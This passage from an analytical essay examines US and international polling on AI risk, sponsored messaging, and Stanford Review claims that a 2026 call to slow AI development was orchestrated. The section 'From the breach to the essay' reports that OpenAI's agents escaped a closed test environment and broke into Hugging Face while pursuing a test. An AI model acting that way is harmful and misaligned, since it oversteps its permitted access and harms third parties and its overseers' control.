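Gallup's figures also count partly against Sacks's theory. Concern fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, even though Coefficient Giving was doubling its spending on AI safety. It then rose eight points in a year, and Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise over roughly the same period. The timing of this rise does fit Sacks's theory, since paid videos were spreading by then.

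A better version of the theory would attribute the 2023 jump to news coverage. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so most people's impressions of it must have come from other people or the media. That year's news included the pause letter and the extinction statement, which both cost very little to produce and reached a huge audience. But it also included stories about students cheating, threats to jobs and ChatGPT itself, and an annual poll can't separate the effects of each. Experience of the product doesn't explain the jump well either, since ChatGPT use grew to 44% of adults by 2026 without raising Pew's overall figure for concern.

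### Who became more worried

Pew's total held steady while the two parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% to 63%, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar split on extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

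Party loyalty explains this more easily than paid videos do. Trump returned to office as a champion of the AI industry, and voters often judge unfamiliar subjects by where politicians they already like or dislike stand. Safety groups have tried to win over conservatives too, but there is no sign in these numbers that it worked.

Young adults fit the campaign theory better, because they watch a lot of online video. According to Gallup, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. But they also have their first jobs to worry about. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

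None of these trends distinguishes people who saw a campaign from people who didn't. A group planning to advertise in 40 cities could make that comparison by choosing 20 at random, advertising only there, and asking residents of all 40 the same questions before and after the campaign.

Polls give some support to Matthew Adelstein's objection that most people fear different things from the billionaires. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Safety donors have done little to promote that fear, and one of the Berkeley creator camp's most popular videos argued against part of it.

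Seven in ten Americans also oppose building data centres nearby, according to a March Gallup survey cited by Oprysko (2026) in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*. HR NEWS attributes this backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. But some safety groups campaign on jobs and children, so safety donors could still have paid to encourage worries about the present.

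### Countries with fewer American campaigns

If American campaigns had produced the fear of extinction from AI, it should be noticeably weaker abroad. In September 2026 Politico commissioned the London firm Public First to ask the same questions in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The American figure was 63%, towards the top of this narrow range.

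In the United States, 17% gave the most extreme answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries. If that average weights the countries equally, the other five averaged 11%. Campaigns could explain a gap of that size, but so could many other national differences.

The other countries are not a clean comparison group, because people there could see some of the same warnings. ControlAI is British, YouTube is available internationally, and Dario Amodei's call for slower development was international news before Public First ran its poll. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of such warnings. Still, Sacks compared the United States only with China, and Americans don't look unusually frightened next to people in five other rich democracies.

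### The headline figures of autumn 2026

Politico's 63% combines three answers, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down as 17% "almost certain", 20% "a significant risk" and 26% "a moderate risk". Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news. "Moderate" was the most common of the three answers, and respondents could take it to mean anything from a 1% to a 40% chance.

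In a post quoted by the newsletter thezvi, the Democratic data analyst David Shor reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", and 80% thought it at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years. The post, as quoted, gives no sponsor or sample size. The survival question was also about whether AI *could* pose a threat, so someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 2% can sensibly answer that this is likely.

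A more direct question produced a much lower figure. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed for the magazine The Argument said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

| Poll | Date | What the result counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
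| Shor | Autumn | It is likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The Argument's poll came before the Hugging Face attack, so events may explain part of the gap between 27% and the later figures. But no two of the four polls in the table used the same wording, so the higher later figures don't establish that fear surged.

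Respondents don't automatically trust the people who warn them, either. About half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings about extinction, while 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

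### How wording and sponsors can inflate support

An advocacy group that pays for a poll can choose the questions and decide which results to publicise. For example, Demand Progress, a progressive group that later campaigned against overriding state AI laws, reported in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) that 63% of adults believed AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question gave biological, chemical, radioactive and nuclear weapons as examples, followed by blackmail, so people who had never connected AI with any of these would have done so before answering. The question covered only whether such uses were possible and mentioned no benefits to weigh against them.

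A neutral version of the question might be whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people over the same period, with the order of the answers reversed for half the sample. Nobody ran that version alongside the original, so it is unknown how much the original wording inflated the result.

Questions about policy vary just as much. Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters told the progressive polling firm Data for Progress that they would support a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Only 48% favoured a pause in Politico's poll later that month, when the alternative was to keep developing AI for its benefits. The samples differ, but a pause alone is the milder proposal, so one would expect it to get more support, not 20 points less. A sponsor who wanted to show public enthusiasm for a pause could choose the first format.

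Offering more answer options changes the results again. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A campaigner can truthfully say that nearly eight in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI development stopped or slowed, though most of them chose slowing it.

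The public still expresses concern about AI when a poll question is well worded. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC Center poll in which 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The question allowed for answers in both directions and mentioned no disasters.

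### Testing messages before using them

Campaigners also use surveys to decide what to say. In a typical message test, a firm randomly divides a sample into groups, shows each group a different message and compares their answers. Suppose support for an AI law is 50% among people who read nothing, 52% among those who read about extinction and 56% among those who read about chatbots and children. The campaign will probably talk about children, even if its staff worry mainly about extinction.

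Trippenbach and colleagues relied on message tests when they advised campaigners not to lead with extinction. The Future of Life Institute hired the firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers risks, benefits, timelines and regulation, and ends with a chapter called "Information & Influence".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "top down", but Roytburg notes that the hundreds of organisations on her map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Message testing could explain the similarity without central control, because groups that test phrases on the same public will tend to find that the same ones work. It also gives her a fair complaint about accuracy, because testers pick the phrase that persuades the most people, which may not be the one that describes the evidence best.

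A successful message test shows that a message can change the answers of people who agreed to read it a few minutes earlier, but not that a campaign changed national opinion, because outside a test people scroll past messages, forget them and hear the opposite from someone else. Companies and political parties test messages too, so safety groups would be unusual if they didn't.

### Agreeing is different from caring

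Pollsters distinguish between agreement, which is what people say when asked about an issue, and salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. Most people will tell a pollster they want safer bridges, but few choose a senator on that basis.

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI that high.

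How important voters say AI is also depends on how pollsters ask. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. Voters could give that answer for every issue on the list, and AI came 11th of 16, far behind the economy's 84%. Shor placed it 22nd of 39, roughly level with crime. When The New York Times and Siena asked voters in September for their single most important issue, only 11 of more than 1,500 named AI or data centres, according to El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*. In the same poll, 82% had an opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 97% for immigration.

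A poll in which 63% see a risk to humanity doesn't show that the public is panicking. It is also weak evidence that propaganda has worked, because people may have given a mild opinion on a question they had barely considered before the poll. How important voters consider the issue would be a better sign of a successful campaign, since campaigners need voters who will act.

Salience did rise quickly in September. Shor wrote that it had increased as much in one week as in the previous year. The newsletter that quoted him linked the surge to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the reaction to the Hugging Face attack. A sudden jump after a widely shared resignation looks more like a response to news than the gradual effect of sponsored videos.

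### How many minds the known campaigns could have changed

Gallup's eight-point rise between 2025 and 2026, the recent change that best fits the campaign theory, offers a rough way to gauge what the paid videos could have achieved. The United States has about 270 million adults, so eight points means that about 21.6 million people changed their answer.

The two ControlAI sponsorships with published figures had 3.4 million views together. Adding 10 million for the Species video about an AI "murder", 6 million for the Berkeley camp's biggest hit and a guess of 10 million for AI in Context makes about 30 million. This total overstates the campaigns' reach, since no sponsor is known for the Species video and the camp's hit defended data centres. But it also leaves out the Future of Life Institute's 30 projects, which have no published view counts, so the last row of the table multiplies the total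 by ten.

The realistic rows assume that 60% of views came from American adults and that each viewer watched three of the videos. All the rows assume nobody moved in the opposite direction.

| Views | American adults reached | Share of them who would have to change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million, each by a different American adult | 3.4 million | 635% (impossible) |
| 30 million, each by a different American adult | 30 million | 72% |
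| 30 million, on the realistic assumptions | 6 million | 360% (impossible) |
| 300 million, on the realistic assumptions | 60 million | 36% |

Even the last row requires YouTube videos to be very persuasive. About three in ten viewers would already have thought AI did more harm than good, so the videos would have had to convert roughly half of the rest. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction shifted people's answers by less than a third of a point on a five-point scale, minutes after they had read them. That average doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, but such a small shift doesn't suggest that videos would convert half of the viewers who didn't already agree.

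Election advertising doesn't support the theory that public concern about AI was manufactured. Safety groups spent up to $39 million on federal races, but about $15 million of that went to a single New York district, where about one in 435 Americans lives.

News reaches far more people than sponsored videos do. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents, representing about 186 million adults, had followed news of the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. If only 4% of them had changed their minds, that would account for the three-point rise since August in the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society. A group that wanted to change public opinion would do better to get one warning onto the evening news than to sponsor dozens of videos. The calculation for bought views doesn't rule out influence through the news.

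### The campaign against effective altruism

Public concern also appeared to grow while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini made this point in September, citing Politico's 63% figure. If they are right, official ridicule may have failed or even drawn attention to the warnings.

The timing proves little. Public First did its polling at about the time the Defense Department's post appeared, and one poll can't show a change. Reuters/Ipsos did repeat its question, and the figure rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. But the September sample had only 1,277 people, and if August's was similar, a difference of up to about four points could be chance. Quinnipiac's figure was slightly lower in September than in March. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown came in the same month as the attacks, so those events could have caused even a clear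 rise. Officials may also have attacked the movement because they could see that people were becoming worried.

The campaign may also have persuaded the people it was aimed at. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in a poll on 18 to 21 September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Much of that gap existed before the attacks began, but the national figure could still have risen if the attacks reassured Trump's supporters while other voters grew more worried.

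## Was the 2026 call to slow AI development orchestrated?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within hours the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division had endorsed it. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argues that effective altruists had been working towards this since July and had used a hacking incident to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article names people, dates and donors, so readers can check it. Many of the ties it describes are real, and one of the main announcements had more professional help than the public knew, but there is no evidence that anyone manufactured the crisis.

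### From the breach to the essay

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, AI agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* reports that they also targeted a second firm, Modal Labs. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were fixated on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

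| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduce AI bills |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish the letter *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page report on the breach |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
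| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 24 September | Pirate Wires reports that a communications firm worked with Coxon |

The employees' short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. A copy from the day after publication has 1,171 names, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Not all the signatories wanted a slowdown. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response.

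Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked at OpenAI for about three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, before he moved to Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views.

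Four days later, Amodei proposed in an essay that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### What the Stanford Review alleges

The Stanford Review's case rests mainly on personal and professional connections. It links Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, to effective altruist organisations through former jobs, political donations and funders. It does the same for METR and Redwood. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2014, and one of the report's authors, Ajeya Cotra, is married to Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Amodei. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris used to date Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over the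 collapse of FTX.

The Stanford Review also relies on timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. Three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, even though his own account was less than a week old and had no followers. The Review concludes that this was "a premeditated media run".

The article combines accusations that need different kinds of evidence. People's CVs are almost enough to show that they share a background. A planned press launch means that people agreed in advance who would talk to which reporter and when, as companies, charities and book publishers routinely do. Staging a crisis would mean causing or inventing the event that others reacted to, and showing this would take evidence that someone in the network knew of the breach beforehand or helped cause it. The Stanford Review presents no such evidence, and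 itself calls the breach "a standalone cybersecurity incident".

### Checking the links

Several of its claims are wrong, unsupported or incomplete.

| The Stanford Review's claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders | He helped found it, but Max Tegmark chairs it |
| Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, is an effective altruist | The article gives no evidence; he is known for "progress studies", whose supporters want more technological and economic progress |
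| Page Hedley of Guidelight has a link to FTX, because its Future Fund gave Longview Philanthropy $17.9 million | Hedley was a director at Longview in 2024 and 2025, and FTX collapsed in 2022 |
| The letter called on the government to slow AI development | The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible |

Most of these mistakes make the network look more closely connected or the letter more drastic. The article also describes Guidelight's Steven Adler as a former employee of the Roots of Progress Institute but omits that he had led product safety at OpenAI, as he wrote in The New York Times in 2025. That job gave him an obvious reason to know lab employees who are worried about safety.

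Other links are better supported. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and METR began inside Christiano's organisation. But these links are as consistent with an ordinary career in a small field as with a plot.

The Stanford Review also notes that Adler gave to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC whose parent group gets most of its money from Anthropic. Glasspool Malone and Malone, whose newsletter is hostile to AI regulation, put Anthropic's 2026 commitment to the parent group at $40 million. Transformer reported that one $20 million gift came with the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. Giving to the same cause as Anthropic doesn't show that Adler coordinated with the company.

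The links to Congress are weaker. The Stanford Review points out that Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. US law bars companies from giving directly to federal candidates, so such rankings normally combine gifts from employees and company PACs. It would also be odd for the safety network to use Obernolte, since some of its leading groups had campaigned only weeks earlier against the draft AI law he wrote with Lori Trahan.

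The supposed conspirators have also fought each other. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for its general counsel's private messages. A year later OpenAI endorsed a letter that Encode had helped to organise. It's hard to see why they would have staged the earlier dispute, so they may simply have agreed on one short text.

### How many ties should we expect?

If each person in a field of 500 knew 20 of the others well, and these friendships were random, any two people would have about a 55% chance of sharing a friend. Ten people form 45 pairs, so an investigator who picked ten people at random should expect to find about 25 pairs with a friend in common. Real friendships cluster around employers, cities and subjects, so people who work on the same problem would usually have more links than this.

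Shared funders are even less surprising. Coefficient supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, so two AI safety nonprofits chosen at random will often both receive its funding. An EA Forum account shows only that someone wanted to read or write there.

The Stanford Review could have cited a tie from Coxon's own life. According to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times, three of the six members of his British maths Olympiad team went on to work for AI labs. One of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic in late August, within weeks of Coxon, for METR, the group investigating the breach. He later warned publicly that humanity might not survive. These ties may only reflect the fact that AI labs hire people who are very good at maths, though they could easily be presented as a plot.

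One can apply the same method to the accusers. David Sacks edited the Stanford Review as a student, and his friend Peter Thiel co-founded it. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, has worked at Thiel's investment firm. None of this shows that Sacks or Thiel had anything to do with either publication's articles about Coxon.

Ties can still help an investigator decide whose emails and contracts might be worth reading. Dated messages in which Guidelight, METR and Coxon agreed on a sequence of announcements would be strong evidence of coordination, but nobody has published any.

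### Coxon's press launch

The evidence of advance planning is much stronger for Coxon's resignation than for the rest of the summer. The Journal published an interview with him before his announcement, so he must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand. His account had no followers when it first posted, so the early reposters didn't find the post by chance. They could have found it through the Journal's article, but a private message is more likely.

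Coxon has confirmed part of this. He told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he also told the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. The early reposters included Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that the 14th person to repost him was a Coefficient programme officer.

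Whether Coxon had professional help is more disputed. Pirate Wires obtained an email in which the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. Two people who knew of the arrangement said the firm was working with him. Coxon answered "Not at all" when Fox News' Bret Baier asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out".

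That answer was misleading even by Coxon's own account, since he had taken advice from people in AI safety. He later told the Washington Post, more narrowly, that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. That could be true if DEY. started the next day. RedState also relays a claim that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If the claim is true, someone at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. The firm's contract with Coxon, if it has one, would show when the work began and who paid.

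DEY. also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and one of the field's best-known pessimists. But the firm's clients don't all share one message. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* lists Timnit Gebru, who traces the field's values to eugenics, among DEY.'s past or present clients.

Some critics go further and describe Coxon as a kind of infiltrator. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, AI researcher Goertzel (2026) points to a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London centre for political technology that has reportedly taken EA money. He also cites a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. He got the scholarship figure from the Capital Research Center and concedes that the records no longer seem to be public. He notes that 80,000 Hours has long advised ambitious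 people to join the labs and change them from within.

Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and this background contradicts the popular story that he was an ordinary programmer who suddenly became afraid. But he doesn't seem to have been an infiltrator. He spent three years making OpenAI's models more capable, and the Journal reports that a friend tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining on safety grounds. Will DePue, a former colleague, remembered him as a "normal researcher". Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested and still owns equity in OpenAI, which a slowdown could make less valuable. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears are sincere.

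### What the network could not have produced

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both companies confirmed it. OpenAI says Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably behind it. OpenAI has since faced lawsuits and investigations over the breach, so it had little reason to invent one to help its critics. OpenAI also published its own evidence on the same day as METR and Redwood's report.

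The letter also fits badly with the Stanford Review's story that it exploited the breach. Its text never mentions the breach and deals entirely with AI systems that automate AI research. Organisers would have struggled to write the letter, get executives at competing companies to agree to it and collect more than 1,100 signatures in the week after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably started earlier. If so, the letter was more planned than a spontaneous reaction, but the organisers can't have planned it around an incident they didn't yet know about.

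A few nonprofits also could not simply have made the executives agree. Amodei has family and historical ties to EA, but Sam Altman and Elon Musk run companies that compete with his, and Musk had fought OpenAI in court. Their agreement was also less sudden than the Stanford Review suggests. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk had signed that year's call for a pause. They may have agreed for commercial reasons, but those would be their own rather than the network's. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a broad slowdown.

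### What it did provide

Guidelight and Encode gave the letter "organizational support", a phrase the Stanford Review quotes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, explains its appeal in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on thezvi. The drafters wrote "pacing" instead of "pause", asked only for preparation, and didn't spell out the danger of extinction, so people with quite different views could sign. This is ordinary coalition-building, but it limits what readers can infer from the number of signatures. Citing the letter as proof that 1,171 insiders wanted to slow down repeats the Stanford Review's mistake.

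Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by company from the evening of publication:

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. The EA network could explain Anthropic's lead, since the company's founders came out of the safety movement. The lead could also arise because the company attracts people who are worried about AI and its chief executive has signed. But 549 people at OpenAI and Google signed too.

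The network also had commentary and expertise ready. Mowshowitz published his long endorsement the day after the letter appeared. Soares had planned to meet one member of Congress after Coxon's resignation, but about six came through the room asking questions, according to a report quoted by thezvi. Three of the five witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI were METR's president, the head of Apollo Research and Kokotajlo.

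It is harder to say how much this help mattered. If each of the ten people in Coxon's chat had 100,000 followers and every follower saw the post, that would make one million views, or about 0.6% of the eventual total. But early reposts can matter a great deal because they put a post in front of reporters and others with large audiences. The help may have decided whether the post spread at all, though most of the audience came through people outside the chat. Lieu's bill came five days before the letter and almost seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so the breach alone was enough to prompt some lawmakers to act.

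Glasspool Malone and Malone make a better criticism. They write that "None of this requires a conspiracy", because people can sincerely share a belief while working for institutions that the same donors built around it. When those institutions cite one another, outsiders may mistake one circle's opinion for a consensus among independent groups. A senator who had read the letter, METR's report and Coxon's posts, and then heard Kokotajlo testify, could easily have taken them for four independent warnings.

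### The four tests

The episode mostly passes the independence test. The breach did not require donor funding, and the letter's signatories included executives whose companies a slowdown would hurt. Coxon's 2022 scholarship, if the records are right, may have encouraged a concern he already had, but it came four years before he spoke out. Without the nonprofits' help, the letter might have had fewer signatories or come out later.

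The account of the breach is accurate, and the letter's claims are cautious. Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast that the breach neither confirms nor refutes. He also said that his former colleagues believed it. Hubinger, a senior researcher, put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade above 10%, which gives Coxon some support, but one researcher can't speak for thousands of employees. The letter doesn't mention extinction, so its signatures don't show whether the employees share Coxon's view.

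The clearest failure is in disclosure, and it is mainly Coxon's. Fox's viewers heard that he had no outside help, but he had at least taken advice and probably had a communications firm working for him that day. Disclosure was better for the letter. A Reuters report, which The Business Times ran as *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, covered the nonprofits' role on the day the letter appeared, and Encode publicly names its financial supporters. METR may also have disclosed too little. Glasspool Malone and Malone complain that it announced about $71 million in new commitments in August without identifying who had promised most of the money. If they are right, readers of METR's report on the breach can't fully judge its interests. The two writers also point out that METR depends on the labs for access to models, which would give it a reason to go easy on OpenAI.

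The balance test gives a mixed result. Opponents of a slowdown were easily heard, since they included the president and the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Concern about present harms also persisted through the summer, and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October centred their case on suicide, delusions and violence. The Senate hearing was less balanced. Three witnesses came from groups that study catastrophic AI risk. They were reasonable experts to call about escaped agents, but the subcommittee could have replaced one of them with a specialist who thought better security would be enough.
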